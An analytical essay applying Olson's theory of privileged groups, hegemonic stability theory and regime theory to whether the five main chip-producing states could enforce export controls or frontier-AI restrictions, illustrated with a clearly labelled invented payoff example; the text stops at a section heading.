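# Can a few chip-producing states enforce AI restrictions without free riding? Olson's privileged groups and hegemonic stability

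## Olson's three kinds of group and the five chip-producing states

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on specialised computer chips, often tens of thousands of them in a single data centre. Few companies can make those chips, or make the machines that manufacture them, and nearly all of those companies have their headquarters in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea. A government that wants to keep some country or company from building a powerful AI system can therefore try to do it through the chips, which are physical objects and a good deal easier to count and withhold than software. The US government has tried since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and of chipmaking tools, the machines that chip factories use. The Dutch and Japanese governments put their own restrictions on tools in 2023. Some people who work on AI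 policy hope that these five producers could one day go further and enforce limits on the most capable AI systems wherever anyone builds them. (Taiwan counts as a state for this purpose because it licenses its own exports, whatever its diplomatic standing.)

Five states trying to keep such a restriction going would face the free-rider problem. Restricting costs money, mostly in lost sales, and the benefit also reaches states that gave up nothing, so each government has a reason to leave the restricting to the others. The economist Mancur Olson wrote the standard account of when groups overcome this problem, and he treated small groups as a partial exception to it. Even people who agree that the five producers are a small group disagree about what follows. Some think a dominant state has to lead or compel the rest, some think a handful of governments can manage by agreement, and some think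 even a handful will shirk.

### Public goods and free riding

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined a public good as one that, once any member of a group has it, cannot feasibly be withheld from the others, such as national defence. Whether something is a public good therefore depends on the group. In Olson's example, a street parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but not for people who need tickets to sit in the stands. He added that one group's public good can harm another group, as a tariff harms people who buy the protected product. Slowing a Chinese weapons programme is likewise a public good for governments that fear the programme, and a loss to China.

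Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. If the Dutch government stops a company from selling a machine to China, Japan shares any safety benefit while Japanese companies keep their own sales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people must contribute to a common effort, such as military service, from cases where they must refrain from something profitable, such as polluting. Chip restrictions involve both. A company that turns down a Chinese order is refraining, while a government that hires export inspectors is contributing, and "enforcement" in the example below covers both. The entry also notes that a free rider problem can exist without any free riders, because nobody has produced the good. The absence of restrictions is therefore weak evidence that governments see no value in them.

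States can punish whoever breaks the rule, but punishing also burdens the state that does it. Suppose South Korea let a company ship forbidden memory chips. Another government would have to threaten tariffs or cut off supplies, damaging its own trade, while the remaining governments shared the benefit of the restored rule. Leaving the punishment to others is called second-order free riding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, penalties replace one free rider problem with another that may be easier to live with, though the group must then use resources on watching and punishing that it could otherwise have saved.

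### Three kinds of group

David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot. Olson turned this observation into a classification of groups.

A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough from the good to provide some of it alone. The group needs no agreement or organisation to obtain the good. Olson claimed only a "presumption" that the good will be provided, because every member might wait in the mistaken belief that another is about to provide it. He doubted that they would all keep making that mistake indefinitely.

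In an intermediate group, no member would provide the good alone, but there are few enough members that each notices whether the others contribute. A member who stops contributing increases the burden on the rest, who may then stop too, so anyone thinking of quitting has to consider that risk. Olson considered it indeterminate whether such a group would get the good, but getting it would require some coordination, if only a tacit understanding.

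A latent group is so large that one member's failure to contribute goes unnoticed. Other members don't react, so no one has a reason to contribute. Such a group acts only when its members face what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments aimed at individuals. Taxes work this way, and so do union rules that make membership a condition of employment.

The five governments are plainly not a latent group, at least for large transactions, which the others can see. Every quarter, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, publishes the share of its sales that goes to China. Lenient licensing and infrequent customs inspections are much harder to see from abroad, which matters because Olson thought noticeability depends on what members actually know about each other. Still, the main question for the five producers is whether they are a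 privileged or an intermediate group.

### Olson's test, with an invented example

A member will provide the good alone if *V* > *C*, where *V* is what the member gains from the good and *C* is the total cost of providing it. Olson also stated this condition in terms of the whole group. If the group gains *V*g in total and the member receives a fraction *F* of it, then *V* = *F* × *V*g, and the condition becomes *F* > *C*/*V*g. For example, a member who receives half of the group's gain will provide the good alone if the cost is less than half of the group's gain.

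A member who buys the good chooses the level of provision, *T*, that maximizes its advantage, *V* − *C*. At that level, one more unit adds as much to the member's own gain as to the cost, or d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. The best level for the group is higher, where the group's extra gain equals the extra cost. A member with a quarter of the benefit stops buying when another dollar would still bring the group four dollars. Even a privileged group therefore ends up with too little of the good, unless its members split each additional cost in the same proportions as they share each additional benefit.

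In this invented example, enforcing a chip restriction is worth 10 to the United States, 3 to Japan, 2 each to Taiwan and South Korea, and 1 to the Netherlands, for a total of 18. Nobody has measured the real values.

| State | Gain from enforcement | Net gain at a cost of 8, with the United States paying alone | Payment at a cost of 12, split in proportion to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 2 | 6.67 |
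| Japan | 3 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Total | 18 | 10 | 12.00 |

At a cost of 8 the group is privileged. The United States gains 10, pays 8, and comes out 2 ahead without anybody's help.

The United States will not go much further, though. Suppose stricter enforcement, with more inspectors and audits, would raise every state's gain by half and cost another 6. The five together would gain an extra 9, so the stricter version is worth having. But the United States would gain only an extra 5 for its extra 6. Its total gain would be 15 and its total cost 14, so its net gain would fall from 2 to 1, and it therefore stops at the weaker version.

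Now raise the cost of basic enforcement to 12. No state pays alone, because even the United States would lose 2. Yet the five together would still gain 6, and the last column of the table shows a division under which every one of them profits. What they lack is a reason for each to stick to its share. If Japan quits, the other four still gain 15 against a cost of 12, so they may decide to cover for it, and Japan may gamble that they will. If the United States quits, the rest have 8 to set against 12 and the restriction collapses. Hence Olson's refusal to predict: the result depends on who believes what about whom. (The smallest set of members who gain even if nobody else pays, here the United States and Japan, has a name, the k-group.)

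### The great and the small

In the privileged case, the United States receives 10/18 of the benefit, about 56 per cent, and pays all of the cost. The other four states pay nothing and receive 8 of the net gain of 10. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and apologised for the word's moral overtones; he meant only that sacrifices and benefits are out of proportion. This happens because once the member with the most at stake has provided as much of the good as it wants, the smaller members already have more than they would have provided for themselves, so they have no reason to add to it.

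Olson thought a large member could seldom credibly threaten to stop providing the good, because it has the most to lose from a cut. In the example, if the United States demanded a contribution from Japan and then stopped providing the good, Japan would lose 3, which gives it a real incentive to contribute. But the United States would lose its own net gain of 2, and Japan knows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on free riding makes the general point that contributors cannot punish the others by withdrawing without harming themselves. A large state that wants contributions therefore needs some means of pressure other than withholding the good.

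Olson's main evidence for the lopsided burden came from military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) predicted that an alliance would have too few resources and that its larger members would pay more than their proportional share, and they supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations. Decades later, in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser recalled that the work began as an attempt to explain why the United States was paying vastly more than its share for NATO in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union threatened its European allies more directly. NATO is a useful precedent for the five producers because it too has one member far larger than the rest, although only the United States and the Netherlands belong to both groups. It also shows that a good can be provided for decades even while its largest contributor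 objects to how much it pays.

Olson expected this pattern only as a tendency, not in the pure form of the example, where the small states contribute nothing. His later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), allows that the result becomes less extreme once one counts income effects (a member that has already contributed a lot becomes more reluctant to contribute again) and any private benefits that come with the public one. Chip restrictions probably have such private benefits. A government that cooperates may win goodwill in Washington or better access to American technology, which it would not get otherwise.

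A laboratory experiment gives some reason to doubt that punishment would make contributions more equal. Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, put 81 people into groups of three at the University of Amsterdam. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pot. In ordinary groups, each token in the pot paid every player 0.5, so a selfish player would contribute nothing, although the group earned 1.5 for each token contributed. In privileged groups, one player, picked at random, received 1.5 from each token and so had a selfish reason to contribute all 20. In half of the sessions, players could also punish each other after seeing the contributions, spending one token to take three from another player.

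When players could not punish each other, the privileged groups contributed more than the ordinary ones, as Olson would expect, but still well short of what would have been best for them. When punishment was allowed, ordinary groups used it to raise contributions, and privileged groups no longer contributed more than they did. In privileged groups, the player with the high return punished less systematically, and the other two responded weakly when punished. Reuben and Riedl suggest that when the big contributor profits from its own contribution, the others may see its generosity as self-interest and feel no duty to return it. The players were strangers in groups of three, playing for about €14 each, so I would not use the result to forecast how five governments with ministries and treaties would behave.

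### Why the number five matters less than it seems

The small number of chip producers does not by itself show that the five can succeed. Russell Hardin, a political scientist, objected to this kind of inference from size in his book *Collective Action* (1982). According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a summary recorded by graduate students, he argued that Olson had conflated two classifications, one by size and one by whether any member gains enough to act. The two often coincide, but they are logically independent. A group of any size is privileged if one member's gain exceeds the cost of providing the good.

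The invented numbers support Olson. If a hundred more states joined and each gained 1 from enforcement, the United States would still gain 10 and pay the cost of 8, so the group of 105 would be privileged. In a group of two states that gained 6 each, neither would pay 8. Nor would any of the original five if their total gain of 18 were divided equally, at 3.6 each. The original group is privileged because its members' gains are unequal.

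Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, were harsher, and called Olson's argument about size either tautological or wrong. They argued that the effect of group size depends on whether a good costs more when more people share it. If a university department needs one shared computer terminal for every two members, a terminal does a tenth as much for each person in a department of 100 as in a department of 10, so the larger group is worse off, as Olson claimed. But a bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and for goods like that, a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to pay. If one person in a hundred would buy the good alone, a group of 10 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has about a 60 per cent chance, and a group of 1,000 is nearly certain to include one.

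Olson had conceded part of this, writing that it was not strictly accurate to make everything depend on numbers and that groups with very unequal interests would do better than others of the same size. The correction still matters for chips, because keeping a machine out of China costs about the same whether five governments or fifty feel safer. The cost does rise with the number of suppliers, since every additional country that can make the machine adds another licensing office to persuade and another customs service to watch.

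The gain can also change. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argued that politics, technology and culture help to determine how many groups in a society are privileged. The 10 assigned to the United States represents its government's judgement of the gain, which an election can change even if the country's factories stay the same.

### Who supplies what

Engineers design an advanced AI chip with specialised software. A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer by lithography, using deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines or, for the finest circuits, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Other tools deposit and etch thin layers of material, and the process uses very pure chemicals, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. The finished logic chip, which does the calculating, sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed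 it data. A stage with few suppliers and no ready substitute is a chokepoint. The shares below are approximate and refer to 2025, the last full year.

| Stage | Main states | Main firms | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | American firms design nearly all advanced AI chips sold outside China |
| Design software | United States | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA (American-based, German-owned) | About three quarters of the market together |
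| Lithography | Netherlands; Japan for older machines | ASML; Nikon, Canon | ASML makes every commercial EUV machine and most advanced DUV machines |
| Other tools | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron; ASM International | A few firms dominate each type; Tokyo Electron has about nine tenths of photoresist-coating machines |
| Chemicals | Japan | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Japanese firms make around nine tenths of advanced photoresist |
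| Logic chips | Taiwan; South Korea and United States | TSMC; Samsung, Intel | TSMC has about 70 per cent of contract chipmaking revenue and a larger share at the leading edge |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea; United States | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | SK Hynix has over half, Samsung and Micron roughly a fifth each |

The count of five is debatable, and Germany is the strongest candidate for a sixth. Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's EUV machines, and Trumpf makes the lasers that drive their light source. Both companies are German, and ASML has no ready replacement for either, so Germany belongs on the list by the definition of a chokepoint. The practical argument for leaving it out is that ASML is the only customer for Zeiss's EUV mirrors, so a Dutch restriction on the finished machines already covers the German parts inside them. That would change if a Chinese firm began to assemble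 its own EUV machines and sought mirrors for them.

The table also shows that Olson's test fits this industry awkwardly. The test assumes that a member who values the good enough can buy it. But the only maker of EUV machines is in the Netherlands, which gains least from enforcement in the example, and the United States cannot withhold a machine that it does not make. It has to pay the Dutch for their lost sales, persuade them, or restrict the sales by law. It tries to do the last through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. Whether the cost to the United States is nearer to 8 or to 12 depends largely on how cheaply it can do one of these things.

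Olson observed that an ordinary association welcomes new members because one member's benefit takes nothing from another's. But when companies agree to hold back output, a rival outside the agreement can expand and take the sales they gave up. Olson concluded that such agreements often need every supplier to join, which gives any single holdout great bargaining power. Chip restrictions combine the two situations. They bring security that all five governments can share, but they also leave room for backfilling, which means selling a buyer what another supplier has stopped selling. Backfilling enriches the holdout and undoes the restriction, so the security is close to a weakest-link good, one whose level depends on the member who contributes least.

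Olson added that a holdout does less damage when it cannot expand cheaply, which fits chips rather well. No Japanese company can replace ASML's EUV machines at any price, so a Dutch refusal to sell them works even if Japan does nothing. But several American and Japanese firms make etching and deposition tools, so if one government blocks a sale, the order can go straight to the other country's companies.

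### Two restrictions that need separate treatment

Today's controls limit what the five producers sell to China, but not the size of the AI systems their own companies may build. They benefit governments that worry about Chinese military power or want to stay ahead of Chinese AI developers, and the cost falls on firms with Chinese customers. The United States might gain enough to carry much of the burden alone, because it has the largest military stake in Asia and is home to most of the companies competing at the AI frontier. Part of its gain is therefore a commercial advantage that it does not share with Japan or the Netherlands.

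A proposed agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) everywhere would also bind the chip-producing states. If it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe, people in every country would benefit, including people in China, and no government could exclude them. The burden would also fall very differently than it does under the present controls. Since most of the leading developers are American, the United States would have to restrain its own companies and give up the lead that those controls help to protect.

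In the invented example, if enforcement still costs 8 and halting its own developers costs the United States a further 5, its total cost is 13 against a gain of 10. The same five states, with the same factories, were a privileged group for the first restriction but are not for the second. Japan or South Korea could bear the extra 5 only by compensating the United States. Licensing offices and customs checks built for the China controls could help enforce either restriction, but a government's willingness to give up sales to a rival is poor evidence that it would give up its own most advanced AI.

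## The view that one dominant state must lead or compel the others

In the invented example, the United States enforces the restriction by itself when doing so costs 8, but nobody can count on enforcement when it costs 12. Some scholars of international politics concluded from real cases of this kind that states need a hegemon in order to cooperate, meaning a state with far more resources or leverage on the issue than any other. This claim is called hegemonic stability theory. Its first proponents took the idea from one economist's account of the Great Depression, and they were concerned with open trade and sound banking rather than export controls.

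### Kindleberger's stabilizer

Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian who had helped plan American aid to Europe after the Second World War, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of 1929 was so deep and long because no country was stabilizing the world economy. Eichengreen and DeLong quote his list of a stabilizer's three jobs in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*. The stabilizer has to keep its market open to distress goods, which producers are desperate to sell in a slump. It has to make long-term loans abroad when other lenders are pulling back. In a panic, it has to discount, which means giving banks cash for assets they cannot otherwise turn into money.

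*The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger 1988) describes how each job went undone. The American stock market boom that began in 1928 cut off lending to Germany, Australia and Argentina. In 1930 Congress passed the Hawley-Smoot tariff, and more than forty countries retaliated. When a banking crisis spread from Austria in 1931, the Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe, while the United States and France had not recognized their international responsibilities. Kindleberger had already written in 1973 that Britain was unable to do these jobs and the United States was unwilling.

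Kindleberger later recast the argument in Olson's terms. The title of Kindleberger (1986), *International Public Good without International Government*, refers to the problem that nobody can tax states to pay for a public good the way a national government taxes its citizens. Cohen explains in *A Really Big Question*, a history of the debate, that Kindleberger treated stability as a public good. The hegemon is then the member that makes the group privileged, and it tolerates free riders in exchange for leading.

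Kindleberger also saw alternatives to a single leader. In 1973 he found it more attractive for states to hand some sovereignty to international institutions, though he thought this was perhaps the least likely outcome. In one of the bad outcomes he listed, each leading power would keep a veto and none would pursue a positive programme. A chip group that needed the consent of all five governments would run the same risk.

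### A hegemon that pays and a hegemon that collects

Kindleberger's hegemon is benevolent, in that it carries more than its share of the burden. In the 1970s the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner developed a coercive version, in which the hegemon pursues its own national interest and may threaten to cut off trade or investment unless others help to pay. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, insisted on separating the two strands because they involve different ideas of what a hegemon does. (He and Robert Keohane also argued that several states can cooperate without one.)

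The two strands lead to different predictions when enforcement costs 12. A benevolent United States will not pay, because it gains only 10. A coercive United States can threaten the other four until each pays in proportion to its gain. It then pays 6.67 itself and comes out 3.33 ahead, so making the threats is worthwhile if they cost it less than 3.33. Japan would come out only 1 ahead under the same division, so its threats would have to cost less than 1. In the coercive strand, second-order free riding is overcome because one member has enough at stake to do the punishing for everybody.

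Compulsion can also produce a restriction that no agreement would. Suppose joining costs the Netherlands 4 in lost sales and benefits it by 1. The Dutch government would refuse to join without compensation, but it would give in if refusing meant losing American goods worth more than 3 to it. The United States would then be exploiting a smaller state, whereas Olson expected the smaller members of a group to exploit the larger ones.

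History gives the theory only moderate support. Krasner looked at six periods of trade policy between 1820 and the 1970s, and by his own account his argument explained half of them. Barry Eichengreen compared the gold standard, the years between the world wars and the post-war system of fixed exchange rates, and found evidence both for and against the theory. Cohen concludes that hegemony is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable world economy. Stein (1984) argues in *The hegemon's dilemma* that open trade in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries grew out of tariff deals in which the hegemon made concessions to win followers. Because history offers no general rule, the case for chips has to rest on the United States' particular leverage over the other four producers.

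### Would a hegemon want the good at all?

Both strands assume that the hegemon wants what it is supposed to provide. The political scientist John Conybeare doubted this in the case of free trade. When a very large buyer taxes imports, foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling there, so they bear part of the tax. A very large seller can similarly make foreign buyers bear part of a tax on its exports. In narrow economic terms, such a state may gain more from exploiting its market power than from opening its market. It can also exclude particular countries from its market, so open trade is not strictly a public good.

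Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought the critics had overstated their case. She drew on the economics of dominant companies, which may keep their prices low to avoid attracting competitors. Similarly, a state that taxes its exports heavily drives its customers to find substitutes, so it may earn more in the long run by taxing them lightly. Conybeare had replied that a state in that position was not really a hegemon, which Gowa found unpersuasive. A hegemon may also lose little by choosing free trade. She cited one estimate that Britain lost at most 4 per cent of its national income by choosing it over the most profitable tariff, and another that the loss was about 0.5 per cent in the very short run. The second estimate became a gain after adjusting for the tariffs that other countries cut in response.

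Gowa also defended the theory's claim that cooperation is unlikely without a leader, arguing that each government's best policy depends on what the others do and that governments know too little about one another's conduct.

Conybeare's objection is weaker for chip controls, because the United States wants them largely for military reasons, and Gowa noted that even the critics allowed for hegemons with political aims. But Conybeare's point about temptation still applies, because if the US government can decide which foreign machines reach China, it can use that power to protect its own companies' sales. Allies who suspect this will be slower to follow.

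### How American law reaches a Dutch or Japanese machine

The US Commerce Department licenses exports from the United States and has two main ways of claiming authority over some goods made abroad.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign machine sold to China ordinarily comes under American law if controlled American parts and software make up more than a quarter of its value. The Commerce Department can lower that threshold to zero for particular products, so that a single controlled part is enough. It did so in October 2023 for some of ASML's less advanced DUV machines, including the NXT:1980i, when they were bound for factories making advanced chips. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, explains that the American claim to control these machines lapsed in September 2024, when the Dutch government began to require licences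 for them itself. The zero threshold thus gave the Dutch a choice between controlling the machines themselves and letting the Americans control them.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the test is how a product came to be made. Take an etching machine that a Japanese company assembles in Japan without buying any parts from the United States:

1. The machine's control unit contains computer chips.
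2. A factory in Taiwan made those chips with the help of American deposition and inspection tools.
3. American law can therefore treat the chips as a direct product of American technology.
4. In December 2024 Commerce extended the rule to many kinds of chipmaking tools that contain such chips.
5. A company that wants to ship the machine to China may then need a licence from Washington.

Almost every modern machine contains chips, and almost every chip factory outside China uses some American equipment, so few toolmakers can be sure of staying outside the rule. Commerce's 2024 version exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, so it applied mainly to tools leaving places such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, including ASML machines re-exported from a third country. One former American official described the rule to Dylan as a "pistol on the table".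 The exemption is also a warning to the Japanese and Dutch governments, because Commerce can withdraw it.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a court can fine a wilful violator up to $1 million per violation and imprison an individual for up to twenty years, and the Commerce Department can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the sale. Companies have more to fear from a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply them with goods or technology that fall under American export law. The department issued one against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in April 2018. Within a month ZTE announced it had stopped its main operations, and it later agreed to pay $1 billion to have the order lifted.

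The rule has already changed the behaviour of the most important chipmaker. In May 2020 Commerce extended it to chips that the Chinese company Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made them, then took no new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, and had stopped shipping to it by mid-September. Commerce did this without a new treaty or a new Taiwanese law.

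### Why allies find it hard to hit back

The Netherlands also has leverage, because ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries, Intel could not expand its most advanced factories, and neither could TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. One might expect this to deter the United States from pressing the Dutch very hard.

The British scholar Susan Strange's concept of structural power helps to explain why it does not. She defined it as "the power to decide how things shall be done", as distinct from relational power, which is getting another state to do a particular thing. In the 1980s many of her colleagues thought American hegemony was fading, because the American share of world output had dropped from a third in 1950 to under a quarter by 1975. Strange called the lost hegemony a myth, arguing that the United States still dominated the main structures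 of the world economy, including technology. Production shares can similarly understate American power over chips. The United States makes no EUV machines and only a small part of the world's most advanced chips, but other countries' production depends on American designs, software and components.

ASML's history illustrates structural power. Congress cut the funding for EUV research in 1996, and Intel set up a consortium to continue it. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out of the consortium, while ASML joined and received a licence to make the machines. Americans had a large say in who would make EUV machines decades before anyone argued about selling them to China. ASML still manufactures under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, another subsidiary develops inspection equipment in San Jose, and American designers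 use American software to design the chips inside the machines.

Dylan sets out three conditions for a middle-sized country to gain leverage from a chokepoint: the larger power must have no easy substitute, it must lose more from a cut-off than the smaller country does, and the smaller country must be able to survive retaliation, which might involve finance or military protection. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably neither of the others, since halting EUV deliveries would wreck the business of its own most valuable company. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule. This suggests that the Netherlands has little leverage, though the officials never faced a serious Dutch threat and can't know how they would have reacted to one.

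The United States also depends on ASML, which limits what it can threaten. A denial order against the company would cut off the machines that Intel and TSMC need, so a threat to issue one is hard to believe. Threats to fine ASML, or to refuse licenses for parts used in particular machine models, are more credible because carrying them out would do the United States less harm.

### How much of the supply a coercer needs

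The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model this kind of pressure formally in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025). The target, which may be a foreign company or a government, can accept the hegemon's demand and keep its supplies, or refuse and lose them. It accepts only if the demand would hurt it less than losing the supplies. They call this limit on what the hegemon can demand the participation constraint.

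In a later model, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show how the cost of refusing depends on the share of supply that the hegemon controls. Suppose a country imports some input from several places, and the hegemon controls a fraction *ω* of those imports. If the hegemon cuts them off, the effective price of the imported input is multiplied by

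(1/(1 − *ω*))^(1/(*σ* − 1))

where *σ*, which is greater than 1, measures how easily one country's version replaces another's. The model uses a value of 6 for ordinary goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. Those two values give the following results.

| Share of imports the hegemon controls | Price multiplied by, if easy to replace (*σ* = 6) | Price multiplied by, if hard to replace (*σ* = 1.78) |
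|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 367 |

The target's total loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because it can buy from its own producers and may spend little on the input. This report has no measured value of *σ* for chipmaking tools. EUV machines probably belong in the right-hand column or beyond it, and etching tools, which several companies make, probably belong somewhere to its left.

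The steep rise near the bottom of the table supports the case for compulsion. If a coalition controls 85 per cent of a hard-to-replace input and forces another country with 10 per cent to join, the loss it can inflict on the target roughly quadruples. A hegemon therefore has good reason to spend effort on the last holdout. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that in finance the United States and its allies, a coalition in which they include all five chip producers, would gain considerably more power if Singapore joined. Because the last member adds so much, a holdout also has more of the bargaining power that Olson described.

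A hegemon can also combine its threats, so that refusing one demand makes a target lose several things at once. It can also choose whether to threaten companies or governments, two options that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare in a separate paper. A company considers only what compliance would cost it, which may be much less than its compliance is worth to the hegemon, so a company can be easier to compel than a government. The foreign direct product rule puts pressure on companies directly. It applies to ASML or Tokyo Electron without any decision by the Dutch or Japanese government. But a government can give orders to companies that the hegemon has little leverage over, such as a Japanese chemical maker that needs nothing from the United States.

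In the magazine article *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) describe using language models to search analysts' reports and companies' earnings calls. Western companies largely reported that they were complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Executives have an obvious reason to say so in public, so this is weaker evidence than shipping records would be.

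### Designing out American parts

Chinese companies responded to the controls by spending more on their own research, according to the same study. Allied companies also have a motive, though a weaker one, to rely less on American technology. The United States has authority over a foreign machine only because of its American inputs, so a toolmaker that got rid of them could sell to whomever its own government allowed. Dylan found that some American officials were reluctant to use the foreign direct product rule because they worried about allies "designing out" American components, but the more common reason was that officials wanted to keep the alliances voluntary.

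This has happened before with commercial satellites. After Congress put them under stricter export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer marketed satellites without the restricted American parts, and China launched some of them.

Designing out controlled parts is harder with chipmaking tools, and the zero threshold makes it harder still. A company can get below a threshold of a quarter of a machine's value by replacing a few expensive parts, but with a threshold of zero it has to replace every controlled part. Under the foreign direct product rule, it may also need chips from a factory that uses no American tools. To do this for an EUV machine, ASML would need a new light source and many other new parts. A maker of simpler equipment might manage it over some years, especially if Chinese customers helped to pay.

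The hegemon's power to compel others is fragile because it depends on a very high market share. In the right-hand column of the table, a fall in the hegemon's share from 95 to 85 per cent removes about three quarters of the price increase. A new supplier therefore does most of its damage to the hegemon while the supplier is still small. Clayton and colleagues give the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

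In their 2026 model, a hegemon can do better by committing to limited demands, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. But those countries have to believe the commitment, and DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, argues that they no longer trust the United States to keep its promises. His essay is a polemic against the Trump administration, but the problem it raises is real for an ally deciding whether to comply. The Dutch government gains little by giving up one class of machine if it expects a demand for the next class a year later.

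Paying allies would carry less of this risk. In the 2025 paper, companies that expect a threat move production home in advance, while offers of aid have a weaker effect because they leave a country that refuses no worse off. By that reasoning, the United States could expect American parts to stay in Dutch and Japanese machines longer if it compensated both countries for their lost sales, though Congress would have to fund the payments.

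## The view that a few states can enforce restrictions by agreement

The United States has to keep paying or threatening its allies for as long as it wants the restriction to last. Other scholars think a few governments can keep a bargain going without a leader, because each would lose more if the bargain collapsed than it would gain by breaking it. If they are right, the five producers could continue controls begun under American pressure even after the United States had lost much of its leverage.

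### What governments get from a standing arrangement

The political scientist Robert Keohane is the best-known defender of this view. In *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), he asked why self-interested governments build regimes, which are sets of principles, rules and procedures that they expect one another to follow on some subject, such as the trade rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). He objected that hegemonic stability theory dealt only with the supply of regimes. It predicted more of them when one state held most of the power, but it could not explain why they often outlived that state's dominance.

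Keohane found an answer in the work of the economist Ronald Coase. Coase had shown that people who harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. Governments never have any of these conditions. Keohane reasoned that a regime is worth building if it supplies some of what they lack and saves more than it costs.

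A permanent committee would reduce the bargaining needed to restrict chip production. Five governments form ten pairs, so each new type of machine could require ten separate negotiations, whereas a committee would hold one. A committee also makes it easier to trade concessions, such as a Dutch concession on lithography for a Japanese one on photoresist. But trades that reach beyond the committee's subject can become harder, because different ministries handle different subjects. If Japan gave up tool sales in return for American military help, its trade ministry would bear the loss and its defence ministry would get the benefit.

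Poor information can also prevent a deal. A government may refuse terms that would benefit it because it suspects the other side knows more. Its partner may sign without intending to comply, or may later find that it can't. To judge these risks, officials need to know how badly their counterparts want the restriction and whether they would keep to it in hard times. Keohane thought officials learned this through routine working-level contact, some of it unauthorised. He expected cooperation to suffer when an issue became prominent in domestic politics, because foreign governments would then see more risk in relying on a partner. By that reasoning, chip controls are hard to agree on, since presidents now bargain over them in person.

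A regime that covers many issues also makes cheating less profitable, because a government that cheats on one issue may face retaliation on the others, and no single issue is worth risking the rest. Japan might gain from quietly licensing more etching tools for China, but not if the other four then excluded it from joint research and early talks on future controls.

To explain why regimes last, Keohane drew on a model of companies that restrain competition among themselves. Communication makes the companies more likely to cooperate, and cooperation makes them communicate more, so the group tends to settle at either a high or a low level of both. The companies need much better conditions to start cooperating than to continue. The United States might therefore need much more leverage to bring allies into a chip regime than to keep them there.

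Keohane's book *After Hegemony* (1984) extended the argument. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2015), he recalled starting from the view that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy and would be less willing to invest in leadership, but that cooperation could persist anyway. Susan Strange, who called the lost hegemony a myth, would have rejected the premise of American decline. If she was right, the survival of post-war institutions is weak evidence about whether states can cooperate without a hegemon, because the United States still was one.

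A hegemon may also leave a regime that has turned to its disadvantage. Van Ham (1992), in *The lack of a Big Bully*, writes that theorists who explain state behaviour by the distribution of power expect this, whereas Keohane and Joseph Nye expected the hegemon to stay, because its interests would by then depend on those of the other members and it would probably lack the power to build a replacement.

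Keohane compared regimes to contracts, though states often bend or renegotiate the terms, and he wrote that any sanctions have to come from the member states rather than the regime itself. He also counted an agreement as voluntary even when a powerful state had narrowed the choices beforehand. If the Dutch government signs because the foreign direct product rule makes refusal expensive, it is still agreeing in his sense. The two views of the five producers therefore differ mainly over whether a regime could last if the pressure stopped, and less over how it begins.

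### The smallest group that gains

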